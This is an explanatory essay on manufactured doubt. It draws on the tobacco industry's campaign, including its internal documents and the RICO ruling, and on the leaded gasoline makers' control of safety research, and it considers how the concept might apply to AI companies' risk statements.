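# Manufactured doubt campaigns as a precedent for AI companies understating risk

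## What manufactured doubt is and how it differs from honest doubt

Manufactured doubt means deliberately misrepresenting knowable facts to make a known or likely harm look unsettled. Historians and public health researchers use the term mainly for companies. In the 1950s, American cigarette makers faced strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer, and spent heavily to persuade smokers and legislators that nobody knew whether it did. Oil companies and makers of leaded fuel have faced the same accusation.

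The companies that build the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems are now accused of manufacturing doubt too. Some critics say that these companies play down dangers their own staff take seriously. Others say that the companies exaggerate the danger because it makes their products sound powerful and invites regulation that suits them. A third group thinks that the tobacco industry is a poor guide to AI, because AI's worst effects, if they come at all, lie ahead. Which view is right depends partly on what counts as manufactured doubt, and the term is harder to apply than it looks.

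### The definition and its conditions

*The science of spin* (Goldberg and Vandenberg, 2021) compared the tobacco, coal and sugar industries, the weedkiller manufacturer Syngenta, and the Marshall Institute, an American think tank that disputed climate science. It identified 28 tactics from these cases and gave a working definition of manufacturing doubt as the "deliberate alteration and misrepresentation of knowable facts and empirical evidence" to serve an agenda, often with money at stake.

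The definition breaks down into three conditions:

- **Knowability.** Someone could have established the fact at the time, with the evidence and methods then available.
- **Knowledge.** The firm knew the fact, or had strong reason to believe it.
- **Intent.** The firm misrepresented the fact on purpose.

Goldberg and Vandenberg state outright that the facts must be knowable and the misrepresentation intentional. Knowledge is only implied, since nobody can deliberately misrepresent a fact they are unaware of. The clause about strong reason to believe goes a little beyond their wording, but without it a firm could avoid the charge by deliberately not investigating.

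Goldberg and Vandenberg's definition requires only that the facts be "knowable," so a campaign can begin while experts are still arguing, provided that the firm misrepresents what the evidence already shows. An older term, manufactured controversy, applies only to confusion about an issue on which experts already agree.

Intent is the hardest condition to prove. Goldberg and Vandenberg concede that it cannot always be determined, and that they based their own judgements of wilful deceit on other writers' phrasing. Many of the tactics on their list also have innocent uses. Health advocates, for example, also exaggerate and hold one-sided conferences without meaning to mislead anyone. In their five cases, legal discovery, in which courts make companies hand over documents, usually settled the question. The most important evidence is therefore what a firm's own papers, tests and staff show it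 believed at a given date.

Manufactured doubt is part of a wider subject, the study of ignorance. The historian of science Robert Proctor calls it "agnotology", a word he got from the linguist Iain Boal in 1992. In the opening chapter of Proctor and Schiebinger's *Agnotology* (2008), Proctor describes three kinds of ignorance. The first is the ignorance that everyone is born into and that research gradually reduces. The second comes from selective attention. European ships brought quinine and the potato home from the colonies, but not the plants that women there used to end pregnancies, and it may be that nobody ever decided to leave that knowledge behind. The third is strategic, where people who know something work to keep others unsure of it. Cigarette makers are his favourite example. Proctor admits that the idea "easily lends itself to paranoia", and his first two categories are a useful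 reminder that most public ignorance is not deliberately produced.

### What it is easily confused with

Manufactured doubt can involve lying, but the two are different. A car dealer who swears that a rebuilt wreck has never been in a crash is lying, but he isn't making a scientific question look unsettled. And a doubt campaign can run for years using only statements that are individually true.

Concealment means keeping evidence of harm from people who would act on it, with or without a false statement. Suppose a factory's chemist finds solvent in the town well, and the managers file the result and say nothing. They have concealed a harm without arguing with anyone about it. Doubt campaigns tend to need concealment as well. Goldberg and Vandenberg documented it in four of their five cases.

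Plenty of secrecy is legitimate. Only three or four people supposedly know the formula for Coca-Cola, and courts keep some information from jurors because it might prejudice them. Proctor calls some ignorance of this sort virtuous. Secrecy becomes concealment when outsiders would need the information to protect themselves, so a firm that hides a toxicity result is concealing it, even if it treats the result as a trade secret.

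Wishful belief is sincere. A mine owner who sends his own sons underground because he is sure the dust is harmless may be culpably wrong, but he is not running a campaign to manufacture doubt. Hype is exaggeration used to sell something. It usually inflates benefits, as when a start-up promises that its software will replace every accountant within a year. AI hype can also inflate danger, because a system that could bring down a power grid sounds worth paying for.

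Honest doubt is uncertainty that the speaker really holds and that the evidence allows. For example, a toxicologist might vote against the rest of her panel because the laboratory rats received doses that no human would ever encounter, then write a minority report that names the study that would change her mind. The case of R. A. Fisher shows why both parts of the definition matter.

### Fisher and the cigarette

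Ronald Fisher created much of modern statistics, including the theory of how to design experiments. He was also a geneticist and a smoker. In the last years of his life he campaigned in letters and lectures against the conclusion that cigarettes cause lung cancer. *Smoking. The Cancer Controversy* (Fisher, 1959) reprints them.

He accepted that smokers got more lung cancer but objected that two other explanations fitted the same figures. An early, undetected cancer, or the inflammation that precedes it, might lead people to smoke. Or a person's genes might incline them both to smoke and to develop the disease. He looked for data on the genetic explanation. Among pairs of male twins in Germany, 24 per cent of the identical pairs had distinctly different smoking habits, compared with 51 per cent of the non-identical pairs. A second set, mostly women, came from a London hospital and included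 27 identical pairs who had grown up apart. In 23 of those pairs the twins had similar smoking habits, which made it unlikely that they had simply copied each other.

The twin data showed that genes influence whether people smoke, but not that the same genes cause cancer. Fisher conceded that genes could not explain the steep rise in lung cancer over the century, but he argued that smoking could not explain it any better, because the disease had risen faster among men while smoking had spread mostly among women. That comparison leaves out the delay of twenty or thirty years or more between taking up smoking and falling ill.

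He could have known better. In a letter of July 1957 he wrote of his fellow statisticians, "None think that the matter is already settled." That same year a study group with members from the American Cancer Society, the American Heart Association and two national research institutes concluded that the evidence established smoking as a cause "beyond a reasonable doubt". *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*, a history of how scientists reached that judgement, also describes a 1959 review in which leading epidemiologists and statisticians answered the critics' objections in detail. By then, anyone who wanted to dispute the fact had a long list of replies to deal with.

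Fisher was also working for the tobacco industry. In the record of the UK Parliament (1957) for 8 July, two days after his first letter appeared, a minister describes him as one of the scientific consultants to the Tobacco Manufacturers Standing Committee. The letter, as he reprinted it, does not mention the connection. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2022) writes in *How can a top scientist be so confidently wrong?* that Fisher took the industry's money.

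Even so, nothing in these accounts shows that Fisher privately believed anything else. Gelman reports that Proctor suspects the cigarette executives were withholding the evidence while Fisher was merely naive. Stolley (1991), in *When Genius Errs*, faults him for refusing to examine all the data and for drawing conclusions too early, and lists the consultancy, his smoking, and his personal and professional quarrels among the possible influences. He had argued this way in other disputes. Yates and Mather (1963), in their admiring Royal Society memoir *Ronald Aylmer Fisher, 1890-1962*, write that he entered controversies indignantly and left obvious objections unanswered.

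On this evidence, Fisher did not manufacture doubt, because he does not meet the knowledge and intent conditions. A private letter admitting that the case against cigarettes was sound would change that conclusion. But his doubt was not fully honest either. He was sincere, but far more confident than the evidence allowed. Some doubt is therefore neither manufactured nor fully honest, and a good deal of real disagreement probably falls into this category.

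The industry could still use Fisher. Goldberg and Vandenberg separate those who manufacture doubt from those who perpetuate it, sometimes unknowingly. Fisher fits neither group neatly, since his arguments were his own. A firm that seeks out and pays such a person can be running a campaign even if he believes everything he writes, so the payment is better evidence of the firm's purposes than of his honesty.

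### A firm that believes itself

If the executives of a chemical company wrongly but sincerely say their product is safe, they have made an honest error and, on a strict reading, have not manufactured doubt. Honest errors can still do harm. Proctor recalls that Thabo Mbeki, then president of South Africa, was convinced by a website he came across late one night that HIV did not cause AIDS, and his views later served to justify a slowdown in efforts against the virus.

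Sincerity doesn't reliably separate honest doubt from manufactured doubt, because a company can arrange for its spokespeople to be sincere. Its managers can stop commissioning studies that keep producing unfavorable results, or route the results through lawyers so that the people who speak in public never see them. The toxicologists may also know something that the chief executive does not, and the press office may know less than either. In Goldberg and Vandenberg's terms, the press office would then be perpetuating, in good faith, a doubt that someone else in the company had manufactured.

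It is fairer to judge a firm by what it had strong reason to believe than by what its spokesman felt. This depends on what a competent reader would have concluded from the evidence the firm held, and on what its managers did when they got bad news. If they ordered a better study and passed the result on, their optimism was probably wishful belief. If they cancelled the study, or moved the scientist who had run it, their sincerity counts for much less. Outsiders can rarely find out which happened until someone leaks the firm's papers or a court demands them.

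### A true statement chosen to mislead

Lung cancer has many causes, and some people smoke into great old age, but these true statements can mislead. Galison and Proctor discuss how in a conversation about the tobacco industry, *How Industry Weaponizes Science and Sows Doubt to Serve Their Agenda*. Smoking causes about 90 per cent of lung cancer, so a speaker who lists a dozen other causes without giving that figure leaves listeners knowing less than before. Pointing to the comedian George Burns, who smoked and lived to 100, has a similar effect.

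These cases meet the definition because the speaker misrepresents the state of the evidence as a whole. The Marshall Institute did something similar in a report it gave the White House, which blamed the sun for rising temperatures. According to Goldberg and Vandenberg, the report's charts showed only the data that supported this claim.

The test for manufactured doubt is whether the speaker leaves out something they know would change the listener's mind on the question at hand. Omission alone is not enough, since every short statement leaves something out. A doctor who warns a lifelong non-smoker about radon in her cellar, for example, has no duty to begin with cigarettes.

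The hardest sentence of this kind to judge is "more research is needed", because it is nearly always true. Galison and Proctor describe it as a form of denial that let cigarette makers look open-minded and still tell a court that they had never called cigarettes safe. The epidemiologists of 1959 also said that the question was open to further study, but they added that it would be a novelty in science to put off all judgement until the last piece of evidence was in. Both sides could have agreed that more research was needed, but they differed over whether anyone should act in the meantime.

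### AI companies and harms that have not happened yet

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. With a major new model, they usually publish a system card, a report on the model's abilities, test results and safeguards. A risk statement is anything a developer says publicly about the danger of its systems, including in system cards, interviews, testimony and investor filings.

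AI poses several kinds of danger. Misuse means using a system to do harm, for example to break into computers or get help making a weapon. Malfunction means that a system fails or behaves in ways its users did not intend, such as by giving false medical advice. Loss of control means that AI systems act outside anyone's effective control, with no clear way to regain it.

Manufactured doubt is harder to identify in AI because the size of some risks can't yet be known. The study group of 1957 could point to people who had smoked and died. AI malfunctions and some misuse also leave cases to count. But severe loss of control and the worst feared misuse have not happened, so nobody can look up their true probability, and a developer who calls these risks small can't be contradicted with established facts as a cigarette maker could. Cigarette makers were once in a similar position. Because the cancers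 took decades to appear, nobody could at first have known what the product would do, and it would be unfair to judge what its makers said then by what scientists knew in 1957.

Some facts about AI risk are knowable now, however, including what happened when a developer tested a model, whether the published account matches it, and what the developer's own people believe. If executives tell their staff that there is a one in ten chance of catastrophe but tell legislators that the chance is negligible, they have misrepresented their own beliefs, whatever the real odds are. Comparing private and public statements would also expose executives who frighten legislators with a danger they privately think is remote.

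## How cigarette makers created a scientific controversy

Leakers and courts eventually made public tens of millions of pages of American cigarette makers' internal documents, which makes these companies the easiest to judge by comparing what they said privately and publicly. The documents include memos from December 1953, when the companies were deciding how to respond to the first strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer.

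### The finding

Two studies published in 1950 compared the past smoking of hospital patients who had lung cancer with that of similar people who did not. Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham interviewed 684 Americans with confirmed lung cancer, and Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill interviewed patients in twenty London hospitals. Of the 649 men with lung cancer in Doll and Hill's study, 2 were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the 649 men without it. The cancer patients were also more likely to have smoked heavily.

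A study like this works backwards from the illness, which left room for rival explanations like the ones Fisher later proposed. In 1953 Wynder published an experiment in which tobacco tar painted on the skin of mice produced tumours. In June 1954 Doll and Hill reported on British doctors whom they had first asked about smoking and then followed. Deaths from lung cancer rose with the amount the doctors smoked.

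Each study had a weakness. Mouse skin differs from human lung tissue, and patients may misremember how much they smoked. But the weaknesses differed, so no single mistake could account for all the results. Anyone who wanted to keep the question open had to discuss the studies one at a time.

Most smokers heard the news from *Reader's Digest*, which ran an article called "Cancer by the Carton" in December 1952. Cigarette consumption fell slightly, and the companies' share prices fell too.

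### The Plaza Hotel meeting

On 15 December 1953 the chief executives of all but one of the major American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York, according to PBS's *A Council of War*. They had invited John Hill, whose firm Hill & Knowlton was the most influential public relations company in the United States. According to the firm's memo of that day, excerpted in the Los Angeles Times (1994), the manufacturers had never before met except at dinners honouring an industry leader, and they wanted a campaign that was "entirely 'pro-cigarettes.'" In a second memo, written on Christmas Eve, the firm called the link to cancer "a serious problem of public relations".

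Hill had quit smoking in the early 1940s for his health. *How a PR Firm Helped Establish America's Cigarette Century* (Brandt, 2007) describes the options he and his staff considered. They thought it shortsighted to attack the researchers personally or just promise that cigarettes were safe. They also distrusted advertising, because everybody knows that advertisers are selling something. Scientists had a reputation for having no stake in the answer, so Hill's staff looked for scientists who already doubted the link between smoking and cancer, especially critics of statistical methods and people with a rival theory of what caused cancer. R. A. Fisher, who later advised the British manufacturers, fit both descriptions.

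The companies also agreed that none of them would seek an advantage by suggesting that its own brand was less risky than the others. The planning memorandum ruled out any claim that filters, toasting or a longer butt made a cigarette "less likely to cause you-know-what". The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, quoted the memorandum in *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009). The pact made commercial sense because a firm that advertised a safer cigarette would be telling smokers that ordinary ones were dangerous. But it also removed the usual reason for a company to publicise a rival's faults, and it held for decades in public statements about disease, even while the companies competed for market share.

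### The Frank Statement

On 4 January 1954 the companies published *A Frank Statement To Cigarette Smokers* (Tobacco Industry Research Committee, 1954) as a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, aimed at an estimated 43 million readers. They acknowledged that the mouse experiments were the work of "doctors of professional standing" but gave reasons to doubt them. They claimed that research pointed to many possible causes of lung cancer, that the authorities did not agree on which was responsible, and that there was no proof cigarettes were among them. They also argued that the statistics could apply just as well to many other aspects of modern life. The companies said they believed their products were "not injurious to health", called the public's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business", and promised to pay for research under a scientist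 of "unimpeachable integrity and national repute".

Much of this was defensible in January 1954. Lung cancer does have several causes, some respected scientists did doubt the link, and the results from the British doctors were still five months away. If the companies had dropped their position when the evidence improved, historians might now see the advertisement as wishful thinking. But according to the D.C. Circuit, the companies maintained for more than forty years that no link was proven, that smoking was not known to injure health, and that more research was needed. The promise to put health before business is now the hardest sentence to defend, because the companies' own papers show that they broke it.

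The campaign also included *Smoke Without Fear*, a 48-page paperback that Donald Cooley worked on with Hill & Knowlton the same year. SourceWatch describes it as published by the editors of a men's magazine and meant for newsstands, so readers would have had little reason to connect it with a cigarette company.

### What the research committee paid for

The Frank Statement announced the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which later became the Council for Tobacco Research. The companies put Clarence Cook Little, a well-known geneticist, in charge of its science. The committee gave most of its money to general research on cancer and the body, in fields such as immunology, genetics, cell biology and virology, and little to research on what cigarettes did to smokers.

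In 1963 the industry's lawyers at Covington & Burling wrote that most of the committee's research was "diffuse" and "not designed to specifically test the anti-cigarette theory". *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*, a Tobacco Tactics page by researchers at the University of Bath, includes that comment and a similar one from the files of the cigarette maker Liggett & Myers in 1958. A sensible funder might have started with basic research, since nobody in the 1950s understood how any cancer begins. But insiders knew within a few years that the work would not settle whether smoking causes cancer, while the companies went on citing it as proof that they were trying to find out.

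The scientists who took the companies' money did not necessarily do anything wrong. Their results could be accurate and still be useless for deciding whether cigarettes caused cancer, and a funder can mislead by choosing which studies to pay for, even if all of them are accurate. Every new grant also gave the companies another reason to say that research was continuing and the question was therefore open.

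The Council had a second kind of grant, called "special projects". According to the evidence the D.C. Circuit reviewed, the companies used these grants to produce favourable results and to develop witnesses who could testify for them in court.

### The Tobacco Institute and the 1969 memo

In 1958 the manufacturers founded a trade association, the Tobacco Institute, and funded it in proportion to their sales. Its staff issued press releases, trained company representatives to deliver a common message and lobbied Congress, where it had 70 lobbyists by 1978. In January 1979 the Institute released its rebuttal to a major report on smoking by the Surgeon General, the US government's chief public health spokesman, the day before the report was published.

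The Institute's staff discussed the method fairly openly among themselves. In 1972 Fred Panzer, a vice president, described the industry's strategy as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". William Kloepfer, the Institute's head of public relations, warned its president in a letter that the industry might face a finding that it was "making false or misleading statements to promote the sale of cigarettes".

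The best-known line about the campaign, "Doubt is our product", comes from a 1969 Brown & Williamson document titled *Smoking and Health Proposal*. *The Cigarette Papers* (1996), a book by Stanton Glantz and his colleagues on the company's internal documents, discusses it. Writers often misattribute the line to R.J. Reynolds, perhaps because Brown & Williamson is now part of Reynolds, and sometimes to Philip Morris.

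The memo is a pitch for a publicity campaign. Its author explained that doubt was the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind, and a way of establishing a controversy. People usually read the line as a confession, and it is a confession of the method. But the author also wrote that people inside the business recognised a genuine controversy, and that a public one would let the company put across the real facts about smoking. The memo alone therefore shows that Brown & Williamson set out to create doubt, but not that the author knew the doubt was false. Showing that requires papers about what the companies' scientists had found.

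### Private papers beside public statements

The table compares some of those papers with public statements on the same subject. All the examples come from the D.C. Circuit's review of the trial evidence.

| Subject | Inside the industry | In public |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy | About 1969: Philip Morris's head of research informs the company's president, Joseph Cullman, about the danger to pregnant women and infants | 1971: Cullman denies in a television interview that there is any such danger |
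| "Light" cigarettes | 1978: a British American Tobacco memo records that most habitual smokers of weaker brands make up the nicotine, and so take in more tar | The companies promote low-tar brands as a reassurance to worried smokers |
| Secondhand smoke | Consultants report that the Tobacco Institute knew a 1981 study linking it to lung cancer was correct | The Institute's advertisements and press releases claim that the study contains a statistical error |
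| Nicotine | 1963: Brown & Williamson's general counsel writes that the firm sells "an addictive drug" | 1982: the Institute compares the attachment to smoking with that to tennis, jogging and candy |
| Nicotine | 1991: a Reynolds research report reads, "We are basically in the nicotine business" | 1994: an Institute official says on television that there is "no chemical addiction" |

These pairs vary in strength. The two nicotine rows compare different organisations, and in one of them the private and public remarks are nineteen years apart. Cullman's case is the most damaging because he received the information himself and then denied it.

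Smokers who switched to "light" cigarettes took deeper or more frequent puffs, or covered the ventilation holes with their fingers, mostly without noticing. The companies' papers show that the industry understood this before public health officials did. William Farone, a scientist at Philip Morris for eighteen years, testified that his colleagues and supervisors tried to keep the company from acknowledging it publicly. This was concealment as well as manufactured doubt, because outsiders could not correct mistakes about light cigarettes while the companies held the best evidence.

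### Reviews of passive smoking

Secondhand smoke worried the companies because it harmed people who had never chosen to smoke. They also suspected that their own studies might produce unfavorable results. In 1988 they set up the Center for Indoor Air Research to fund secondhand smoke research that would appear independent.

In *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998), Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero measured how closely the conclusions of review articles were associated with their authors' ties to the tobacco industry. Review articles summarise existing studies, so their authors have more or less the same evidence to work from. Barnes and Bero collected 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995, and classed an author as affiliated with the industry if he or she was known to have taken its money or joined in activities it sponsored. Two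 assessors who did not know the authors' names or the study's purpose scored the quality of each article.

Authors with industry ties wrote 31 of the 106 reviews, and 29 of those concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. Barnes and Bero then controlled for each article's quality, topic and year, and whether it was peer reviewed. Only affiliation still predicted the conclusion. The odds of finding no harm were about 88 times as high for affiliated authors, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 16 to 477. The interval is wide because very few affiliated authors reached a different conclusion, but even its lower end is a very large effect.

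The study doesn't show that money changed anybody's mind. The companies could have got the same result by finding people who already agreed with them, which is what Hill's staff had set out to do in 1953. Either way, a doctor who counted the reviews would have found that more than a third concluded there was no harm. Among reviews by authors with no known industry ties, the figure was about one in eight.

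### How the papers came out

For decades the companies won nearly every case that smokers brought against them, often by arguing that smokers knew the risk and chose to take it. Their position changed in 1994, when thousands of pages that Merrell Williams, a paralegal, had copied from Brown & Williamson's files reached the press, Congress and Stanton Glantz at the University of California, San Francisco. The first research based on internal industry documents followed in 1995. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* describes its publication as the point at which the public health field stopped treating the companies as possible partners.

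That same year, Mississippi sued the manufacturers for the cost of treating sick smokers through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Other states followed. The argument that smokers had chosen to smoke was harder to use against a state government, and the states had the money and lawyers to demand far more documents than any individual could. Four states settled separately. In November 1998 the other forty-six and the District of Columbia signed the Master Settlement Agreement, under which the companies agreed to pay roughly $206 billion over 25 years and to restrict their marketing. The agreement also dissolved the Council for Tobacco Research, the Tobacco Institute and the Center for Indoor Air Research. The papers went into archives that anyone can now search.

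Liggett, the smallest major manufacturer, had already admitted that smoking causes cancer and is addictive, and had helped the attorneys general against the other companies.

The settlement paid the states, but no judge had ruled on whether the companies had lied. That question went to trial in a case the federal government had brought in 1999 under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), which Congress wrote with organised crime in mind. The government had to prove that the companies had run a joint enterprise through a pattern of crimes, in this case mail and wire fraud. Each letter, press release or broadcast sent to further a scheme of deception could count as a separate crime. The trial opened in September 2004 and lasted nine months, with 84 live witnesses and almost 14,000 exhibits.

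In August 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled against the companies, concluding that they had lied about disease, addiction, their control of nicotine levels, "light" cigarettes, marketing to young people and secondhand smoke, and had suppressed research and documents. But the government failed to prove that they had deliberately held back feasible designs for a less dangerous cigarette.

### What the judge required as proof of intent

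Fraud requires a specific intent to deceive. A company can form that intent only through its people, so the D.C. Circuit considered what those who made, ordered or approved each statement believed. Because people seldom record an intent to deceive, the court allowed a judge to infer intent from circumstances.

A recurring pattern justified the inference that executives knew their public statements were false. Company research established some fact, such as that nicotine is addictive, memos acknowledging it circulated inside the company, and then a chief executive or someone of similar rank told the public the opposite. The government did not have to prove that a particular memo had reached that executive, because knowledge so widespread in the company made it reasonable to think that he knew. It was also enough that he spoke with reckless disregard for the truth. Judge Kessler called it "absurd"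 to believe that such senior people had no idea their statements were false.

Philip Morris hired Farone in 1976 to help develop a less hazardous cigarette, and he took the job as an admission that smoking was harmful. He testified that he had never talked with a scientist at the company who said smoking didn't cause disease. When he discussed the science with executives, they asked how the company should respond and did not question the findings.

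This standard partly solves the problem of the sincere spokesman, because a firm gains little by keeping its press officer ignorant if the court can also examine the person who approved the press release. Judge Kessler had at times gone further, using a theory of "collective intent" that adds together what various employees knew without identifying anyone who meant to deceive. The appeal judges doubted that theory, but they upheld her decision because she had also relied on the narrower standard.

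### The companies' defence

The companies argued that they had taken part in a scientific debate. In its petition to the Supreme Court, R.J. Reynolds (2010) described the statements as opinions about continuing disputes, or as true on at least one reasonable reading, and said nobody had shown that any individual believed them to be false. Altria Group, the parent company of Philip Morris, asked in its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2010) whether a corporation could intend to defraud if no particular person in it did. The question is fair, and the D.C. Circuit had shared some of the concern behind it, but the judges thought the evidence about senior executives was strong enough that they did not need to answer it.

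The companies' best version of the argument concerned secondhand smoke. Judge Kessler had found no scientific consensus on it before the Surgeon General's 1986 report, and some scientists disagreed even afterwards. The appeal judges replied that consensus did not matter, because a company commits fraud if it knows that what it says is false, whatever other people know. In 1980 a Philip Morris scientist had read a paper reporting damage to the airways of exposed non-smokers, found little to criticise and called it "an excellent piece of work which could be very damaging". The companies never challenged the accuracy of this finding or similar ones. They had also hidden their part in many statements about secondhand smoke, but the judges treated this only as consistent with guilt, accepting that companies often do it without meaning to defraud anyone.

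Several of the companies' other defences concerned the meaning of words. They said that the definition of "addiction" had changed and that they had kept to the older, narrower one. This defence might have worked if their representatives had not also testified that nicotine caused no "dependence". They said that "light" described tar measurements that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, allowed them to publish, but some of their light cigarettes had more tar than regular cigarettes from the same company. The judges held that, in any case, a half-truth can be fraud if the speaker means it to mislead.

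The companies also argued that no reasonable buyer could have relied on their denials, because the public already knew that smoking was dangerous. Yet they had spent half a century calling the matter unsettled. The court answered that a false statement is material if it concerns something a reasonable buyer would care about, whether or not the buyer believes it.

Finally, the companies claimed the constitutional right to petition the government, which protects lobbying even when its motives are selfish. The appeal judges held that it does not protect deliberate falsehoods. Judge Kessler had set aside six charges that rested on testimony to Congress, and the appeal judges did not decide whether she needed to, since more than a hundred others remained.

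The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2010. The companies kept their past profits because the D.C. Circuit had ruled during the trial that the federal racketeering law gave judges no power to take them. Judge Kessler's order required the companies to stop using words such as "light" and "low tar", to keep their litigation documents open to the public, and to publish corrections. They fought over the wording for years, and the first corrections appeared in American newspapers and on television in November 2017.

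## How the makers of leaded fuel controlled the evidence

For about forty years, the makers of leaded gasoline paid for nearly all the research on whether it poisoned the public, so unlike the cigarette companies, they seldom had to dispute studies by scientists they did not employ.

### A profitable additive

On 9 December 1921, engineers at General Motors' research laboratory discovered that a few grams of tetraethyl lead, a liquid compound of lead, stopped a gallon of gasoline from knocking. Knock, which occurs when some of the fuel ignites at the wrong moment, had limited engine power. Treating a gallon cost about a penny. Kovarik (2005) reports in *Ethyl* that Thomas Midgley, who ran the fuel research, calculated in 1923 that leaded gasoline could take a fifth of the market and earn about $36 million a year.

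Leaded fuel went on sale in February 1923 under the name "Ethyl", and its label did not include the word "lead". The next year General Motors, the chemical firm DuPont and Standard Oil of New Jersey became partners in a new company, the Ethyl Corporation, to sell it.

Physicians had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, but they did not know whether the small amount in car exhaust could hurt anyone. In October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service of "a serious menace to the public health", because lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets. *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) reports that one official wanted experiments. The director of the division that would have run them objected that they might take a year and recommended relying on the industry for data. When the Surgeon General asked DuPont's chairman about the risk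 to the public, Midgley replied that the companies had considered it very seriously. Although "no actual experimental data has been taken", they were confident that the average street would have too little lead on it to detect.

### A government study with a company veto

General Motors and DuPont realised that nobody would trust a purely private study, so in September 1923 General Motors agreed to pay the federal Bureau of Mines to investigate, on condition that the Bureau gave the press no progress reports. At first the Bureau could report its final conclusions fairly freely. But in June 1924 General Motors obtained the right to comment on manuscripts before publication, and within months the Ethyl Corporation had the right to approve them. Bureau officials kept the word "lead" out of their internal letters in case newspapers got hold of them.

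The companies spoke publicly about the results when they were favorable. In July 1924, before the Bureau had published anything, a General Motors research director told the American Medical Association that the results would show no danger of lead poisoning from exhaust, even after prolonged exposure.

On 31 October the Bureau announced that the danger of lead building up in the streets was "seemingly remote". Its staff had exposed animals to exhaust from engines burning leaded gasoline. But critics, among them Alice Hamilton of Harvard, a leading authority on industrial poisons, pointed out that the staff had kept the cages well ventilated and had not let lead dust accumulate. That test could hardly detect the harm Clark had predicted. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, had already refused to study the additive for General Motors because the terms gave him too little freedom.

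### The deaths at Bayway

The Bureau made its announcement in the middle of a scandal over poisoned workers. In the last week of October 1924, men making tetraethyl lead at Standard Oil's Bayway plant in New Jersey began to hallucinate and turn violent. Rosner and Markowitz count five deaths and 35 severe poisonings among 49 workers. Men had already died at the General Motors site in Dayton and at DuPont's plant in Deepwater, New Jersey, which workers called "the House of the Butterflies" because so many of their colleagues snatched at imaginary insects. Historians disagree about the total number of deaths. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, gives 13 to 15 known deaths at the three plants, while Kovarik's figures add up to at least 19.

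In public the companies blamed the workers. Midgley poured tetraethyl lead over his hands in front of reporters and blamed the injuries on men who had ignored instructions. According to a confidential DuPont report that Kovarik quotes, all three companies already knew how hazardous the substance was. DuPont engineers had visited the Standard Oil plant that September, a month before the deaths, and considered its precautions "grossly inadequate".

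Emery Hayhurst of the Ohio Department of Health advised the Workers' Health Bureau, a labour group that opposed leaded gasoline, while also consulting for Ethyl without the public's knowledge. He secretly passed the group's criticisms to federal officials so that they could prepare replies. He also wrote an unsigned editorial for the *American Journal of Public Health* endorsing the claim of "complete safety". Readers would have taken the editorial for the view of the profession.

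New York City, Philadelphia and several states banned leaded gasoline. Ethyl suspended sales in May 1925, and the Surgeon General called a conference.

### Kehoe's rule

More than a hundred people from industry, labour and public health met in Washington on 20 May. Robert Kehoe, a young Cincinnati physician whom General Motors had hired the year before to investigate hazards in the plants, spoke for the companies. He promised that if anyone could show "an actual danger to the public", "the distribution of gasoline with lead in it will be discontinued from that moment". But he said nobody should discard so useful a material "on the basis of opinion" (reprinted in Nriagu 1998, *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*).

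The historian Alan Loeb later called this the Kehoe Rule. Under this rule, a useful product stays on sale until someone shows with facts that it is harmful, and then sales stop at once. Kehoe did not specify who would judge the facts, how much proof would be enough or who would pay for the research, and nobody could have enforced his promise in court.

The rule appealed to many people in the room, partly because the critics had little data. Most of the evidence came from the companies and the Bureau of Mines. The medical director of a New York hospital suggested reversing the rule, so that leaded gasoline would stay off the market until someone had shown conclusively that it was not poisonous. But as J. F. Cole pointed out in 1975 in defence of leaded gasoline, nobody can prove that a substance is absolutely safe. Applied strictly, the proposal would keep almost any new product off the market.

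As a compromise, the conference asked the Surgeon General to appoint seven experts to study the risk to the public, using only public money. In January 1926 they reported "no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded gasoline, provided that the authorities regulated it. They also warned that longer and wider use might lead to chronic disease "of a less obvious character", and they wanted the study to continue. The press reported the first conclusion as a finding that leaded gasoline was safe. The Public Health Service declined to pay for further work and took Kehoe's advice to leave it to "the industry most concerned". Sales resumed in June.

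### Why the rule protects whoever runs the studies

Kehoe's rule would work tolerably well if independent scientists were looking hard for harm. Under the rule, a dangerous product stays on sale until someone pays for a study capable of detecting the harm and publishes the result. If the chance of that is one in five each year, the product will stay on sale for five years on average. If its maker can reduce the chance to one in fifty, the average rises to fifty years. As with the tobacco research grants, the maker can do this through its choice of studies, without falsifying any results.

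The lead industry built and equipped the Kettering Laboratory at the University of Cincinnati for Kehoe, financed most of his research and paid all of his salary except for one dollar a year from the university. He was also Ethyl's medical director. In a letter to the university's president, he called the laboratory "the only source of new information" on safe limits for workers and the public.

According to Loeb's analysis, which Nriagu follows, Ethyl would benefit whether or not leaded gasoline was safe. If it turned out to be harmless, the company had been right to sell it. If it was harmful, proof would take decades, and the company would keep its profits in the meantime while the public bore the harm. The company could always tell critics that their studies left some uncertainty, as every study does. By the early 1970s American refiners were adding more than 270,000 tons of lead to gasoline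 a year.

The lead industry funded research on whether its product was harmful, whereas cigarette makers mostly paid for research that avoided that question about theirs. Few outsiders had the money to check the lead industry's findings. Who pays for the evidence also matters when AI companies ask for more proof before governments regulate them.

### The claim that lead was natural

To learn what lead from gasoline did to people, Kehoe needed to compare exposed people with unexposed ones. For the unexposed group, he chose workers at the Dayton plant who did not handle tetraethyl lead. He found lead in their blood and concluded that it was a normal part of the human body. When critics objected that these men worked in a contaminated factory, he went to a village outside Mexico City. He found lead in the villagers too and took this as confirmation. He also found lead in the pottery they cooked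 in and ate from, but he dismissed this.

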